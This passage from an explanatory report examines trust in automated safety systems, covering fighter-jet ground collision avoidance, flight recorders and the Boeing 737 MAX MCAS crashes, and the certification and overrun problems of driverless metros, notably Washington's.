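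Ordinary squadron pilots had not helped develop the system, so their views are a better guide to how it would perform in service. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) used a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots to test a standard model of why people adopt technology. Finding the system useful was strongly associated with reported use, but only moderately associated with finding it easy to use. Because the survey measured everything at once, it cannot show whether pilots used the system because they found it useful or came to find it useful after using it. Only about 12% had experienced an activation, so most were judging the system without having felt it work.

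The Air Force also planned a four-year field study of how trust changed as pilots got used to the system, with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea (Lachance, 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*). *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler et al., 2017) reported from interviews after the first year that F-16 pilots generally liked the system and trusted it appropriately. News of lives saved strengthened their trust. Unexpectedly, activations did not harm reputations.

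When the system developed a fault, pilots tended to blame the hardware. This helps explain why they continued to trust the software, since a broken sensor on one aircraft is little evidence against the design that all the aircraft share. The reasoning is sound only if the hardware was at fault, which a pilot can seldom establish from the cockpit.

### Why false alarms mattered more than reliability

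Pilots care more that the system does not interfere unnecessarily than that it can save them, because a pilot may fly for years without needing to be saved. A badly tuned system, however, could interfere on any low-level flight. Nearly all of a pilot's own evidence is therefore about how the system behaves when it is not needed.

On an ordinary flight, a perfect Auto-GCAS and a broken one both do nothing, so the absence of nuisance activations gives pilots a reason to leave the system on but almost no reason to believe that it will rescue them. For that belief, they rely on assurance from the test programme and stories of other pilots' rescues. The chevrons help a little, because they show that the software is tracking the ground.

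Nuisance activations also affect safety directly, because a safeguard protects nobody while it is off. Imagine one system that would prevent 98% of crashes but annoys pilots so much that they switch it off half the time. It prevents

0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49, or 49% of crashes.

A system that would prevent only 90% of ground collisions, but that pilots never switch off, prevents far more of them than a more capable system that pilots often switch off. The same problem arises when developers disable a coding tool's safeguards because the tool keeps blocking harmless commands.

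Avoiding unnecessary interventions is thus a matter of safety, but it requires a capable system. A less accurate system would have to act earlier to prevent the same crashes, and would interrupt more pilots who were in no danger. Better maps and predictions let the software wait until almost no pilot would object to the intervention. In this case, trust depended on the safeguard's own ability to distinguish a pilot in trouble from one who was flying low on purpose.

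There is still only weak evidence for ranking false alarms above reliability. All 15 test pilots had experienced a system that was both reliable and nearly free of false alarms, so their interviews could not show how they would have reacted to one that rarely gave false alarms but sometimes failed to prevent a crash. They had also worked on a programme whose rules put avoiding interference above avoiding collisions, and Skoog, who directed the tests, was one of the researchers. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that the pilots' involvement may have made them too positive and that interviews cannot establish causes. Testing the ranking would require an experiment that varies false alarms and missed rescues separately.

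### How many pilots it has saved

The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports that the Air Force credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Lockheed Martin also lists 12 F-16s saved, along with 13 pilots. Since the F-22 has a single seat, the combined total is 15 aircraft and 16 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower figure of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The count of 15 aircraft dates from April 2022, so the true number may now be higher.

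There is little doubt that the system saved three F-16 pilots who lost consciousness in flight, because they could not have responded to a warning. One was a student who passed out during a hard manoeuvre. Head-up display video shows the aircraft rolling upright and pulling out of its dive as the student came round. The other two lost consciousness over Nevada in 2020. Popular Science reported that the system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other.

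Whether other cases count as saves depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Lockheed Martin accepts only one of the three F-22 saves, according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*. In that case, over Alaska in June 2020, a disoriented pilot rolled almost upside down and dived at about 600 mph. The F-22 has a simpler version of the system, which acts at a preset altitude and has no terrain map. Over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the system only sounded a warning and the pilot recovered unaided, so warnings can work when the pilot is conscious and able to fly. The Air Force Safety Center counted this as a save because the pilot had not realised that the aircraft was descending.

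A failure rate also cannot be calculated from a list of saves, because the list omits times when the system should have acted and did not. The list does show that the system works outside tests, which is what sceptical pilots and other services most want to know. By 2022, the Air Force had installed the system on all its active F-22s, nearly all its F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy plans to start fitting it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

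### Whether protected pilots fly lower

Pilots who believe that Auto-GCAS will always intervene may take risks they would never have considered without it. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who overtrust the system in this way might treat it as a combat tool. Its designers had assumed that pilots would fly as before.

Three of the 15 test pilots said that the system would change the way they flew. One reported being more comfortable at lower heights. Even if the 15 had been a random sample of fighter pilots, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. What pilots say in interviews may also differ from how they fly.

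The chevrons make the problem harder, because pilots can use them to judge how much lower they can go. But they also let pilots pull up before the system does and help them understand what it is doing. Pilots who tested the system during development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Ho and colleagues later found that the chevrons could change how squadron pilots flew as well.

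If the system prevents 98% of crashes, riskier flying would cancel the reduction in pilot deaths only if it led to 50 times as many dives that would end in a crash without the system. However, the 98% comes from past accidents, in which pilots had mostly not meant to be so close to the ground. Pilots who fly low deliberately may get into situations that the tests never covered. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to measure how low pilots fly with and without the chevrons, which would be better evidence than asking them.

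## Flight recorders and the Boeing 737 MAX

A flight recorder stores what happened on a flight so that people can work out the cause of a crash and prevent similar ones. It cannot pull an aircraft out of a dive, as an automatic ground collision avoidance system can. Investigators had recorder data within days of the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, and soon identified the software involved. A second MAX crashed less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

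### What the recorders store

A large airliner carries two recorders, usually in the tail, the part most likely to survive a crash. The flight data recorder keeps the last 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading. Newly built aircraft must record at least 88 types of measurement, and some record more than 1,000. The cockpit voice recorder records the pilots' voices, radio calls and background sounds, from which investigators can often work out engine speed or when a warning sounded.

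*Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists what both recorders must withstand: an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, a fire at 1,100°C for half an hour, and the pressure 20,000 feet under water. A beacon sends out sound pulses for 30 days after entering the water.

Voice recorders on American airliners have had to keep only the last two hours of sound, and they record over anything older. If pilots make a serious error but land safely and fly on, the recording is soon lost. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco mistook a taxiway for the runway and flew over another aircraft before climbing away. The airline did not realise how serious this was until the recorder had erased the crew's conversation. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement,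 New Aircraft Production* (2026) refers to at least 28 cases since 2003 in which recordings were lost this way. The new rule requires 25 hours of sound on new aircraft, and a 2024 law extends this to existing airliners by 2030. The FAA estimated that the change would add at most about $5,200 to the cost of a new aircraft.

### What pilots feared and what they won

Pilots objected mainly on privacy grounds, a concern 37 commenters raised when the FAA proposed the longer recordings. Their unions feared leaks and punishment. Some also argued that crews would censor themselves if their employer might listen, which could weaken cross-checking between pilots.

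American pilots already had several protections. Congress bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio. A committee that usually includes the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union listens to the recording and writes a transcript, and only the relevant parts of the transcript become public. The FAA may not use a recording to fine pilots or act against their licences. But the FAA says it has no power over what an airline does with a recorder once investigators return it, and it told pilots to raise the issue with their employers. The Independent Pilots Association, a union, complained that other countries use recordings in criminal cases.

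The FAA has not required cockpit cameras, citing privacy, security and cost. The NTSB argues in *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* that video would have helped greatly in understanding what the crews did in both MAX crashes.

### How a recording leads to a repair

Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, may take part. The manufacturer therefore cannot decide what the regulator sees, as the robotaxi company Cruise tried to do with video of a crash in 2023. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first MAX crash, from Indonesia's investigation agency, KNKT, opens with a warning that it is not meant to assign blame or liability.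 Courts can still do so separately.

Airlines also learn from flights that end safely. In flight-data monitoring, they routinely download measurements and use software to search for hard landings, steep approaches and other deviations from normal flying. Many airlines let only a few trusted people, often from the pilots' union, identify the crew. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially. In the United States they send reports to NASA, which removes their names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

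Investigators can only recommend changes, but a regulator can order them through an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly the aircraft without the fix. It can also ground every aircraft of the type. After the first MAX crash, much depended on which of these powers the FAA would use.

### How one sensor could push the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose higher when it is already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. The similar handling helped Boeing sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly after a short computer course, with no simulator training.

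MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. A small vane on each side of the nose measures the angle, but MCAS used only one vane per flight. When that vane indicated a steep angle and a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, for up to about ten seconds.

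Pilots could interrupt MCAS with a thumb switch that turned the stabiliser back. After they released the switch, MCAS waited five seconds and then pushed the nose down again if the vane still indicated a steep angle. A broken vane would keep indicating a steep angle for the whole flight, so the cycle could repeat until the pilots switched off the stabiliser's motor.

Pilots had not been told that MCAS existed, either in their manuals or in their training. They might also have expected a message if the two vanes disagreed, because earlier 737s had one, but on the MAX the message worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

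Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The design therefore did not have to meet the strict rules for catastrophic failures, including the ban on relying on a single part.

### What the Lion Air recorders revealed

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Divers recovered the data recorder three days later. Its readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes differed by about 21 degrees from the take-off run until the crash, and a false stall warning shook the captain's control column for most of the flight.

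After the crew raised the flaps for the second time, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes, and the pilots brought it back up each time. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. These figures from KNKT show the change. A lower stabiliser setting means the tail is pushing the nose further down.

| Time (UTC) | Pilot flying | MCAS pushes nose down | Pilot corrects | Setting afterwards |
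|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:25:40 | Captain | 6 seconds | 8 seconds | 6.3 |
| 23:30:18 | Captain | 6 seconds | 9 seconds | 5.5 |
| 23:31:00 | First officer | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | First officer | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | First officer | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 |

The first officer pulled back with a force of up to 103 pounds, but the aircraft kept descending.

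Investigators could tell from the flight data alone that the first officer had corrected too little. The voice recorder, which divers found in January 2019, helped explain why. The captain had never told him how much correction the aircraft needed, and the first officer had spent much of the flight searching a handbook for the right checklist and reading it aloud. Investigators could not determine why the captain had not told him.

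The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, whose crew landed safely. The data recorder held a complete audit trail of that flight, but nobody routinely reads a crash recorder before the next departure, so the next crew took off without knowing what it contained. People relied on the written log instead, and the earlier crew had left out the stall warning and the repeated nose-down movements. A replacement vane was miscalibrated, and the mechanics who tested it had not recorded the results, although their procedures required them to.

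### Why the second crash still happened

A month after the crash, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018) published the main recorder findings. Boeing and the FAA had already acted on them. The FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual for a stabiliser that moves by itself, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* describes how pilots received instructions but no formal training. Airlines kept flying the aircraft while Boeing began to rewrite the software.

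This response relied on the same assumption as the original design, that pilots would recognise the problem in time. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a software fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every three years. It still judged the written instructions sufficient for the time being.

Counting crashes would not have settled the matter at that stage. Suppose that a sound airliner has one fatal crash in 5 million flights. In the roughly 500,000 flights that the MAX made before its grounding, the expected number of crashes would be 0.1. The chance of at least one is then

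1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095, or about 1 in 10.

One crash could be bad luck, but the chance of two or more is about 1 in 200. The recorder had already provided more useful evidence than the number of crashes by revealing a mechanism that could affect any MAX with a faulty vane. The FAA had the information it needed to ground the aircraft, but misjudged how well pilots would cope.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had again responded to a false reading from one vane. The crew at first followed the new instructions and switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

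Investigators still disagree about parts of this crash. Ethiopia's final report blamed an electrical fault for the false reading, whereas the NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off. The NTSB also thought the crew could have recovered the aircraft with the procedures they had. France's investigators, who had read the recorders for Ethiopia, also wanted a closer examination of what the crew did, according to AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*. All three had the same recordings, which established the order of events to within fractions of a second, but they still had to judge how well an ordinary crew should have coped.

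### What led to the grounding

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, before anyone had read the aircraft's flight recorders. Many other countries followed, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March, relying on evidence from the wreckage and a satellite record of the flight. Airliners continually broadcast their position and height, and anyone with a receiver can log the signals. Flightradar24 had used such signals to publish detailed data on the Lion Air flight, and the Ethiopian aircraft had climbed and dipped in a similar way. In the wreckage, investigators found the screw that moves the stabiliser in a position that would push the nose down.

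The recorders confirmed the similarity a few days later. The flight track was available sooner, but it contained no information about vanes or MCAS. Regulators could infer so much from an erratic track because they had already learned from the Lion Air recorder what could cause one.

### What the documents showed about certification

Flight recorders don't record how an aircraft was approved, so congressional investigators reviewed some 600,000 pages of emails, test results and other paperwork and conducted about two dozen interviews. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result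 catastrophic. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

Democratic staff wrote the congressional report, and its language is harsher than an Annex 13 investigation would allow. The Phnom Penh Post reported that a review by international regulators also criticized the FAA, finding that it lacked the staff and expertise to evaluate MCAS fully. Boeing and the FAA said the approval had complied with the rules. The committee replied that the rules were at fault if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

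Until then, airlines and foreign regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's certificate. The documents showed that they had trusted it too much, since the people who checked the aircraft had not fully understood it.

### The redesign and the return to service

Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both vanes agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can now always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required a working alert when the vanes disagree, and simulator training for pilots. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, a former airline pilot, flew the aircraft himself before signing the November 2020 order that allowed it back into service.

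Other regulators took longer to approve the aircraft. EASA ran its own review and gave approval in January 2021. China did not approve the changes until December 2021, and its airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. The regulators had access to much the same findings, although trade tensions between China and the United States may explain part of China's delay.

### Whether passengers came back

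Surveys suggested that many Americans would not fly on the MAX. CBS News' *Americans who know of Boeing's 737 Max don't want to fly on* reported a December 2019 survey of 2,135 Americans, taken during the grounding, in which only 20% of those who knew of the MAX thought it safe and would fly on it straight away. A year later, after the FAA's approval, an Ipsos (2020) survey of 1,005 Americans found that 57% were unlikely to fly on a MAX at that point and 26% were likely to. When asked to imagine that it had been back in service for six months, 45% were unlikely to fly on it and 37% were likely to. Imagining a short track record therefore made some people more willing to fly, but fewer than half of those who had been unwilling.

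Passengers behaved very differently. American Airlines resumed MAX flights on 29 December 2020, told passengers which aircraft they would be on and let them switch for free. Skift (2021) reported that all but one of the airline's 14 MAX flights in the first week were more than 90% full, compared with an average of 65% across the airline in the first nine months of 2020. However, this was a holiday week, and officials and aviation enthusiasts filled some of the seats on the first day. United's experience is more informative because it covers a longer period. United had offered passengers a similar choice, and a spokesperson told TravelGumbo that it ended the offer because "swaps were minimal".

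Passengers might have avoided the MAX earlier, when choosing a flight. Zhang (2020), in *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*, looked for this in seat maps for American's flights from Miami to New York in August 2020, the month the airline then expected the MAX to return. Five daily flights were due to switch to the MAX halfway through the month. On 1 March, these flights had an average of 29.6 occupied seats for dates before the switch and 29.0 for dates after it, a difference well within chance. After adjusting for price, day and departure time, Zhang estimated that a MAX flight had 1.7 fewer occupied seats, or about 6%, but this result was only weakly significant. Seat maps measure bookings imperfectly, and few people had booked yet, but avoidance on the scale the surveys suggested should have been visible.

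### Whether the records created trust

Hardly any passengers read accident reports, so a flight recorder can affect their trust only through other people. In INFORMS's *When Boeing’s 737 MAX Returns to the Skies, It Will Be Flying* (2020), Arnold Barnett, an MIT statistician who supervised Zhang's work, predicted that MAX flights would be full. He reasoned that the plane would return only after experts around the world agreed that Boeing had solved the problem, and that passengers had good reason to accept their judgement. American Airlines' pilots had also promised not to fly the MAX until they were satisfied, and passengers could see them back in the cockpit.

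A Twitter poll by the aviation journalist Jon Ostrower gives some support for this. Of 3,231 voters, 60.4% said they would be comfortable flying on the MAX (Runway Girl Network, 2020). His followers probably knew far more than the average passenger about the investigation and the redesign, but people who choose to follow an aviation journalist and vote in his poll may also simply like aircraft more.

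The Ipsos figures fit the theory less well. Only 20% of respondents had a lot of confidence that the FAA puts safety first when it approves an aircraft, and another 33% had a little. Almost twice as many thought that airlines put profit before safety as thought the reverse. Only 39% were at least somewhat familiar with the crashes, and 3% ranked the aircraft's maker or model as their most important consideration when buying a ticket, compared with 41% for price. *The 737 Max Is Back* (Russell and Unnikrishnan, 2021) concluded that most passengers did not know they were on a MAX. Passengers who do not know which aircraft they are on rely on it without having judged it.

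Attitudes also improved before any regulator had approved a fix. Zhang describes a study by Stephen Rice in which the share of people willing to fly on the MAX in future rose from 32% to 46% within six months in 2019, while the aircraft was still grounded. Fading memories explain this rise better than confidence in the investigation does.

The evidence is stronger that the recorders influenced the people who decide whether an aircraft may fly. Without the recorders, engineers might not have known what to redesign, and regulators would have had little basis for approving the result. Whatever passengers believed, they could board the MAX in 2021 because the people making that decision had been persuaded it was safe.

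A later accident tested the same arrangement when records were missing. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The voice recorder had recorded over the event before anyone secured it, and Boeing could not find any paperwork for the factory work in which employees had removed the panel and left out its bolts. Investigators worked out what had happened from the panel itself, photographs and interviews, but could not identify who had done the work. Searches on the travel site Kayak that excluded the MAX 9 rose fifteenfold, according to AVweb's *Booking Tool Allows Passengers To Opt Out Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, though this does not show how many people changed their flights. In a poll after the accident, reported in Value the Markets' *AP-NORC Poll*, about 7 in 10 Americans still considered flying safe, but only about 2 in 10 had a great deal of confidence that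 airliners were properly maintained.

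## Driverless metros

Sixty cities run metro trains that need no staff aboard, whereas airliners still carry two pilots. Metros run on closed tracks, and a train in trouble can usually stop. Since the 1960s, engineers have therefore built one system to drive the train and another to stop it, so a driving mistake need not be dangerous. Regulators mainly want evidence that the stopping system works. The stopping system on Washington's metro failed in 2009, nine people died, and automatic driving did not return for fifteen years.

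### Four grades of automation

The rail industry grades automation by what the staff on a train still have to do.

| Grade | What the equipment does | Who must be aboard | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops the train if the driver passes a red signal | A driver | Many older lines |
| 2 | Drives from station to station | A driver in the cab, who watches the track and takes over in emergencies | Victoria line, London |
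| 3 | Drives, with nobody in the cab | An attendant, who works the doors and can drive in an emergency | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| 4 | Drives, works the doors and responds to emergencies | Nobody | Dubai, Vancouver |

Only grade 4 is unattended operation. Staff in a control room can stop a train or talk to its passengers, but they look after many trains and cannot immediately take over driving.

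UITP, the international association of public transport operators, counted 2,279 km of grade 4 lines at the end of 2023 in its *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). That was 11% of the world's metro length and 75% more than at the end of 2020. In 2000 there were 205 km, in 13 cities. Riyadh has since opened a driverless network of 176 km, which Gulf News' *List* ranks as the longest in the world.

Most of the recent growth comes from new lines in Asia. Converting an old line is harder because the operator has to replace the signalling, replace or heavily modify the trains, and protect the platform edges while passengers keep using the line. Paris converted line 1 in 2011 and 2012. The United States has moved more slowly. McMurray (2026), in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, describes Honolulu's automated line, a planned one in Los Angeles and Washington's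 hope of converting its Red Line.

### One system to drive and another to stop

London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with a simple version of the design. Coils at the front of each train picked up electrical signals from the rails. One signal was a safety code that the train had to receive continuously. If the code stopped, a valve opened and the brakes halted the train. The train also picked up separate driving commands, such as where to start slowing for a station, but only where it needed them. An operator in the cab worked the doors and started the train by pressing two buttons at once.

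A missing or wrong driving command could make the train late or stop it in the wrong place, but it could not send the train into an occupied section, because the train would receive no safety code there and its brakes would come on. The designers had made the absence of a signal mean "stop", so the most common faults, such as a broken wire or a dead transmitter, stopped the train just as a train ahead would.

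Engineers now call the two parts automatic train operation, which drives, and automatic train protection, which stops the train if driving becomes unsafe. On many new lines, trains report their positions by radio, and computers beside the track send each train a point it must not pass. The protection computer on board repeatedly works out the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time. If the brakes can be relied on to slow the train by a metres per second every second, and d metres remain, that speed is

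v = √(2ad).

With a = 1 and 200 metres left, the limit is 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. With 50 metres left, it is 36 km/h. Real systems lower the limit further to allow for slopes, delays in applying the brakes and uncertainty about the train's position. If the train exceeds the limit, the protection computer applies the emergency brakes, whether a person or a program is driving. It also stops a train that loses radio contact for too long.

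Only the protection system needs the strictest evidence, so the driving software can be complicated, and engineers can adjust it to save energy or improve punctuality.

### What regulators ask to see

European railway standards rank safety functions by how rarely they must fail dangerously. At the top rank, safety integrity level 4, the acceptable rate is between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion:

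10⁻⁹ ≤ failures per hour < 10⁻⁸.

Each level allows ten times as many dangerous faults as the level above it. A fault that needlessly stops a train does not count as dangerous, so engineers try to make every fault stop the train.

Suppose a line has 50 trains, each running 6,000 hours a year. At the highest failure rate level 4 allows, a protection function would fail dangerously about once in 333 years across the fleet. Demonstrating that rate from service alone would take 300 million hours without a dangerous failure by the 3/n rule, or a thousand years on this line. As in aviation, engineers therefore calculate the hardware's failure rate from its parts and rely on a prescribed development process for the software.

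The supplier brings the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It defines the system, lists the hazards and explains how the design controls each one. It also sets conditions for the operator, such as how often to inspect the equipment. An assessor who had no part in the design looks for gaps in the argument before the safety authority decides whether the line may carry passengers.

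Errors can still get through a strict process. In March 2019 two trains collided in Hong Kong while the operator was testing a new signalling system without passengers. Investigators found that a programming error had made the train protection malfunction. In Delhi in 2017, a train on automatic trials ran through the buffers at a depot days before its line opened, and the line kept its drivers until 2024.

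Train protection prevents collisions between trains, but it does not detect someone who has fallen onto the track. Drivers watch for people, although they often cannot stop in time. Take a train entering a station at 42 mph, or 18.8 metres per second, with a driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 1.3 metres per second squared. It needs

18.8 + 18.8² ÷ (2 × 1.3) ≈ 155 metres

to stop, most of the length of a 180-metre platform. Doors along the platform edge keep people off the track in the first place. According to International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, 85% of stations on automated lines had them. Other lines, including Vancouver's, use sensors that stop trains when something enters the track.

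Platform doors also create a gap in which a person can become trapped. In Shanghai in January 2022, an elderly passenger was stuck between the train and the platform door. A safety check kept the train from leaving until staff who were trying to help operated the controls wrongly and took that door out of the check. The train then moved off and fatally injured the passenger.

### What engineers proved about Paris line 14

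Paris opened line 14, its first driverless metro line, in 1998. Matra Transport supplied the train control system and developed its safety-critical software with the B method, a way of writing programs together with mathematical proofs that they are correct.

Engineers using the method begin with an abstract description of what the software may do. It might require, for example, that the software never let a train enter a section occupied by another. They rewrite the description in more and more detail until a program can translate it into code. At each step, they prove that the new version does nothing that the previous one ruled out. The proof covers every input the description allows, not just the selected inputs a test would try.

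The finished code had about 86,000 lines, and the proof consisted of roughly 27,800 small theorems. Software proved about 92% of them automatically. Engineers had to guide it through the remaining 2,250 or so, which took about seven months of one person's work. They dropped the usual tests of individual software components, and the developers reported finding no errors in the proved code during later testing or service.

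The proofs showed only that the code matched its specification. If the engineers had overlooked a hazard, the code could have passed every proof and still been dangerous. The proofs also depended on the track equipment locating trains correctly and the brakes working as specified. The computer could also make errors, so the designers attached check codes to the data it processed. If the check codes stopped matching, the system put the train into a safe state.

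### How much passengers' behaviour shows

Passengers can see that the train has no driver, and few know how engineers checked its software, but they board anyway. Gulf News reports that Riyadh's metro attracted nearly 2 million passengers in its first week and that Dubai's has carried more than a billion since 2009. By contrast, most people in the UBS survey expected to refuse to fly on a pilotless plane.

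Growing ridership, which UITP describes as a sign of people's trust in metros, is better evidence of reliance, because many commuters have no practical alternative and ridership counts leave out anyone too frightened to travel. Few published surveys cover the same passengers before and after a line becomes driverless. Paris line 1 made a better test possible, because for about a year it ran trains with and without drivers on the same track. Passengers who distrusted the driverless trains could have waited for one with a driver, so comparing how full the two kinds were would have measured avoidance directly.

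### How Washington's safeguard failed

Washington's Metro ran trains automatically from its opening in 1976, with an operator always in the cab. It detected trains with track circuits, which send an electrical signal through the rails of each section of track. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal from the receiver at the other end, so the system treats the section as occupied. A broken wire also interrupts the signal, which makes an empty section look occupied and stops the trains behind it.

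On 22 June 2009 a track circuit near Fort Totten station failed, showing its section of track as empty while a train was standing in it. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains that unwanted oscillations in the circuit's electronics produced a false signal, which the receiver accepted as the real one.

That train had stopped because the fault had also cut off its speed commands. Its operator, who was driving by hand, thought he was too close to the train in front and expected to move again shortly. The train behind was running automatically. Its permitted speed had dropped to zero, but 39 seconds later, at 4:57:20 p.m., the limit returned to 55 mph. Power to the track failed 48 seconds later, as the second train ran into the first. Nine people died, including the operator of the second train.

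Driving and protection depended on the same false information about where the trains were, so separating them could not help. A proof like the one for line 14 would not have prevented the collision either, because it would have assumed that train detection worked. In findings reproduced in *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*, the investigators called for safety analyses to include failures of train detection.

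The transit authority, WMATA, had already had a warning in 2005, when two pairs of trains nearly collided near Rosslyn station after a track circuit failed to detect trains. Archived data later showed that the circuit had been faulty since at least 1988, the earliest year on record. The archive, like the recorder on the Lion Air aircraft, held evidence of a fault that nobody had acted on in time.

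After the near-collisions, WMATA developed a better test for track circuits and issued bulletins requiring it. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. If crews had used it after recent work near Fort Totten, they could have found the fault. The NTSB also blamed the manufacturer for not supplying a maintenance plan that would detect false signals, and criticised a local oversight committee that lacked the authority to enforce safety.

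WMATA switched off automatic driving after the crash, although the driving software had not caused it. Operators driving by hand had more reason to keep looking ahead, but they still relied on the same track circuits. The aftermath was much shorter in Osaka, where a driverless train failed to brake at the end of the line in 1993, injuring 217 people. Service resumed six weeks later, after engineers had installed and tested back-up equipment. The engineers suspected a few relays in one system, whereas Washington had track circuits throughout its network.

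### What had to be shown before automatic driving returned

WMATA now had to persuade the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, a newer regulator that can keep a project out of passenger service. The commission's *Minutes* (2025) describe a review that took nearly five years. WMATA had to identify the hazards, estimate how likely and serious each one was, and show how it would control them. The commission checked that WMATA had completed each step of this certification process. According to WTOP's *Metro to begin transition to self-driving trains in December* (2024), WMATA also cited a 2022 review by other transit professionals that found automatic trains improve safety.

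Operators still stay in the cab and must switch to manual driving when they approach people working on the track. Staff caught two errors in November 2024. A mechanic had wrongly sealed a train's protection switch in the "off" position, and an operator noticed only after leaving a station. Later that month, automatic signalling at Glenmont directed a train towards an occupied platform, and a supervisor stopped it. It is unclear whether the train protection would have intervened.

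The commission approved automatic driving on the Red Line on 9 December 2024, and trains began using it six days later.

### How automatic driving has run since

The new problem was that trains often overran their stopping points at platforms. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) reported 133 of these overruns in the first weeks, 119 of them during automatic driving. WMATA traced some to operators pressing the wrong buttons and changed the operators' training.

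By April 2025, Red Line trains had overrun 217 times in automatic mode and 21 times in manual. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission then refused to let WMATA use automatic driving on other lines. In its *Minutes* (2025) for that month, the commission argues that an overrunning train could hit track workers, and that passengers might not be able to use every door in an emergency. WMATA replied that other transit agencies did not treat overruns as a safety issue. FOX 5 DC's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission raises concerns about automated trains, overruns* reports that WMATA also pointed to 99.97% reliability and no red-signal violations.

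The two sides disagreed about what the figures meant, but not much about the figures. WMATA's *ATO Update* (2025) gives a success rate of 99.98% over 1,158,288 automatic stops on the Red Line. That means it missed about

0.0002 × 1,158,288 ≈ 230 stops,

or one in 5,000. This would be an intolerable failure rate for train protection, but missed stops are failures of the driving system, which the protection system is there to back up. The commission's objection was that train protection does not prevent every kind of harm an overrun can cause.

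In May the commission approved the Yellow and Green lines, and in June the remaining three. Officials told WTOP that experience had shown automatic trains to be safer and more efficient than manual ones. The June approval came with six conditions, including disabling a button that cancelled station stops and analysing at least 180 days of overruns once every line was running automatically. The problem nevertheless continued:

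| Period | Overruns | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| January to 29 October 2024 | 111 | Mostly manual |
| January to 29 October 2025 | 538, or 1.8 a day | Mostly automatic |
| Reported in June 2026 | 7.5 a day | Automatic on all lines |

The first two rows come from the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025), and the third from WMATA's *Safety & System Readiness Update* (2026). The fourfold rise between the last two rows may be partly an artefact, because the 2025 average includes months when several lines still ran manually and the two organisations may count overruns differently. Overruns were still the most frequently reported safety event in May 2026. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Minutes* (2026) record that new software was helping, but that the commissioners doubted it would prevent all overruns.

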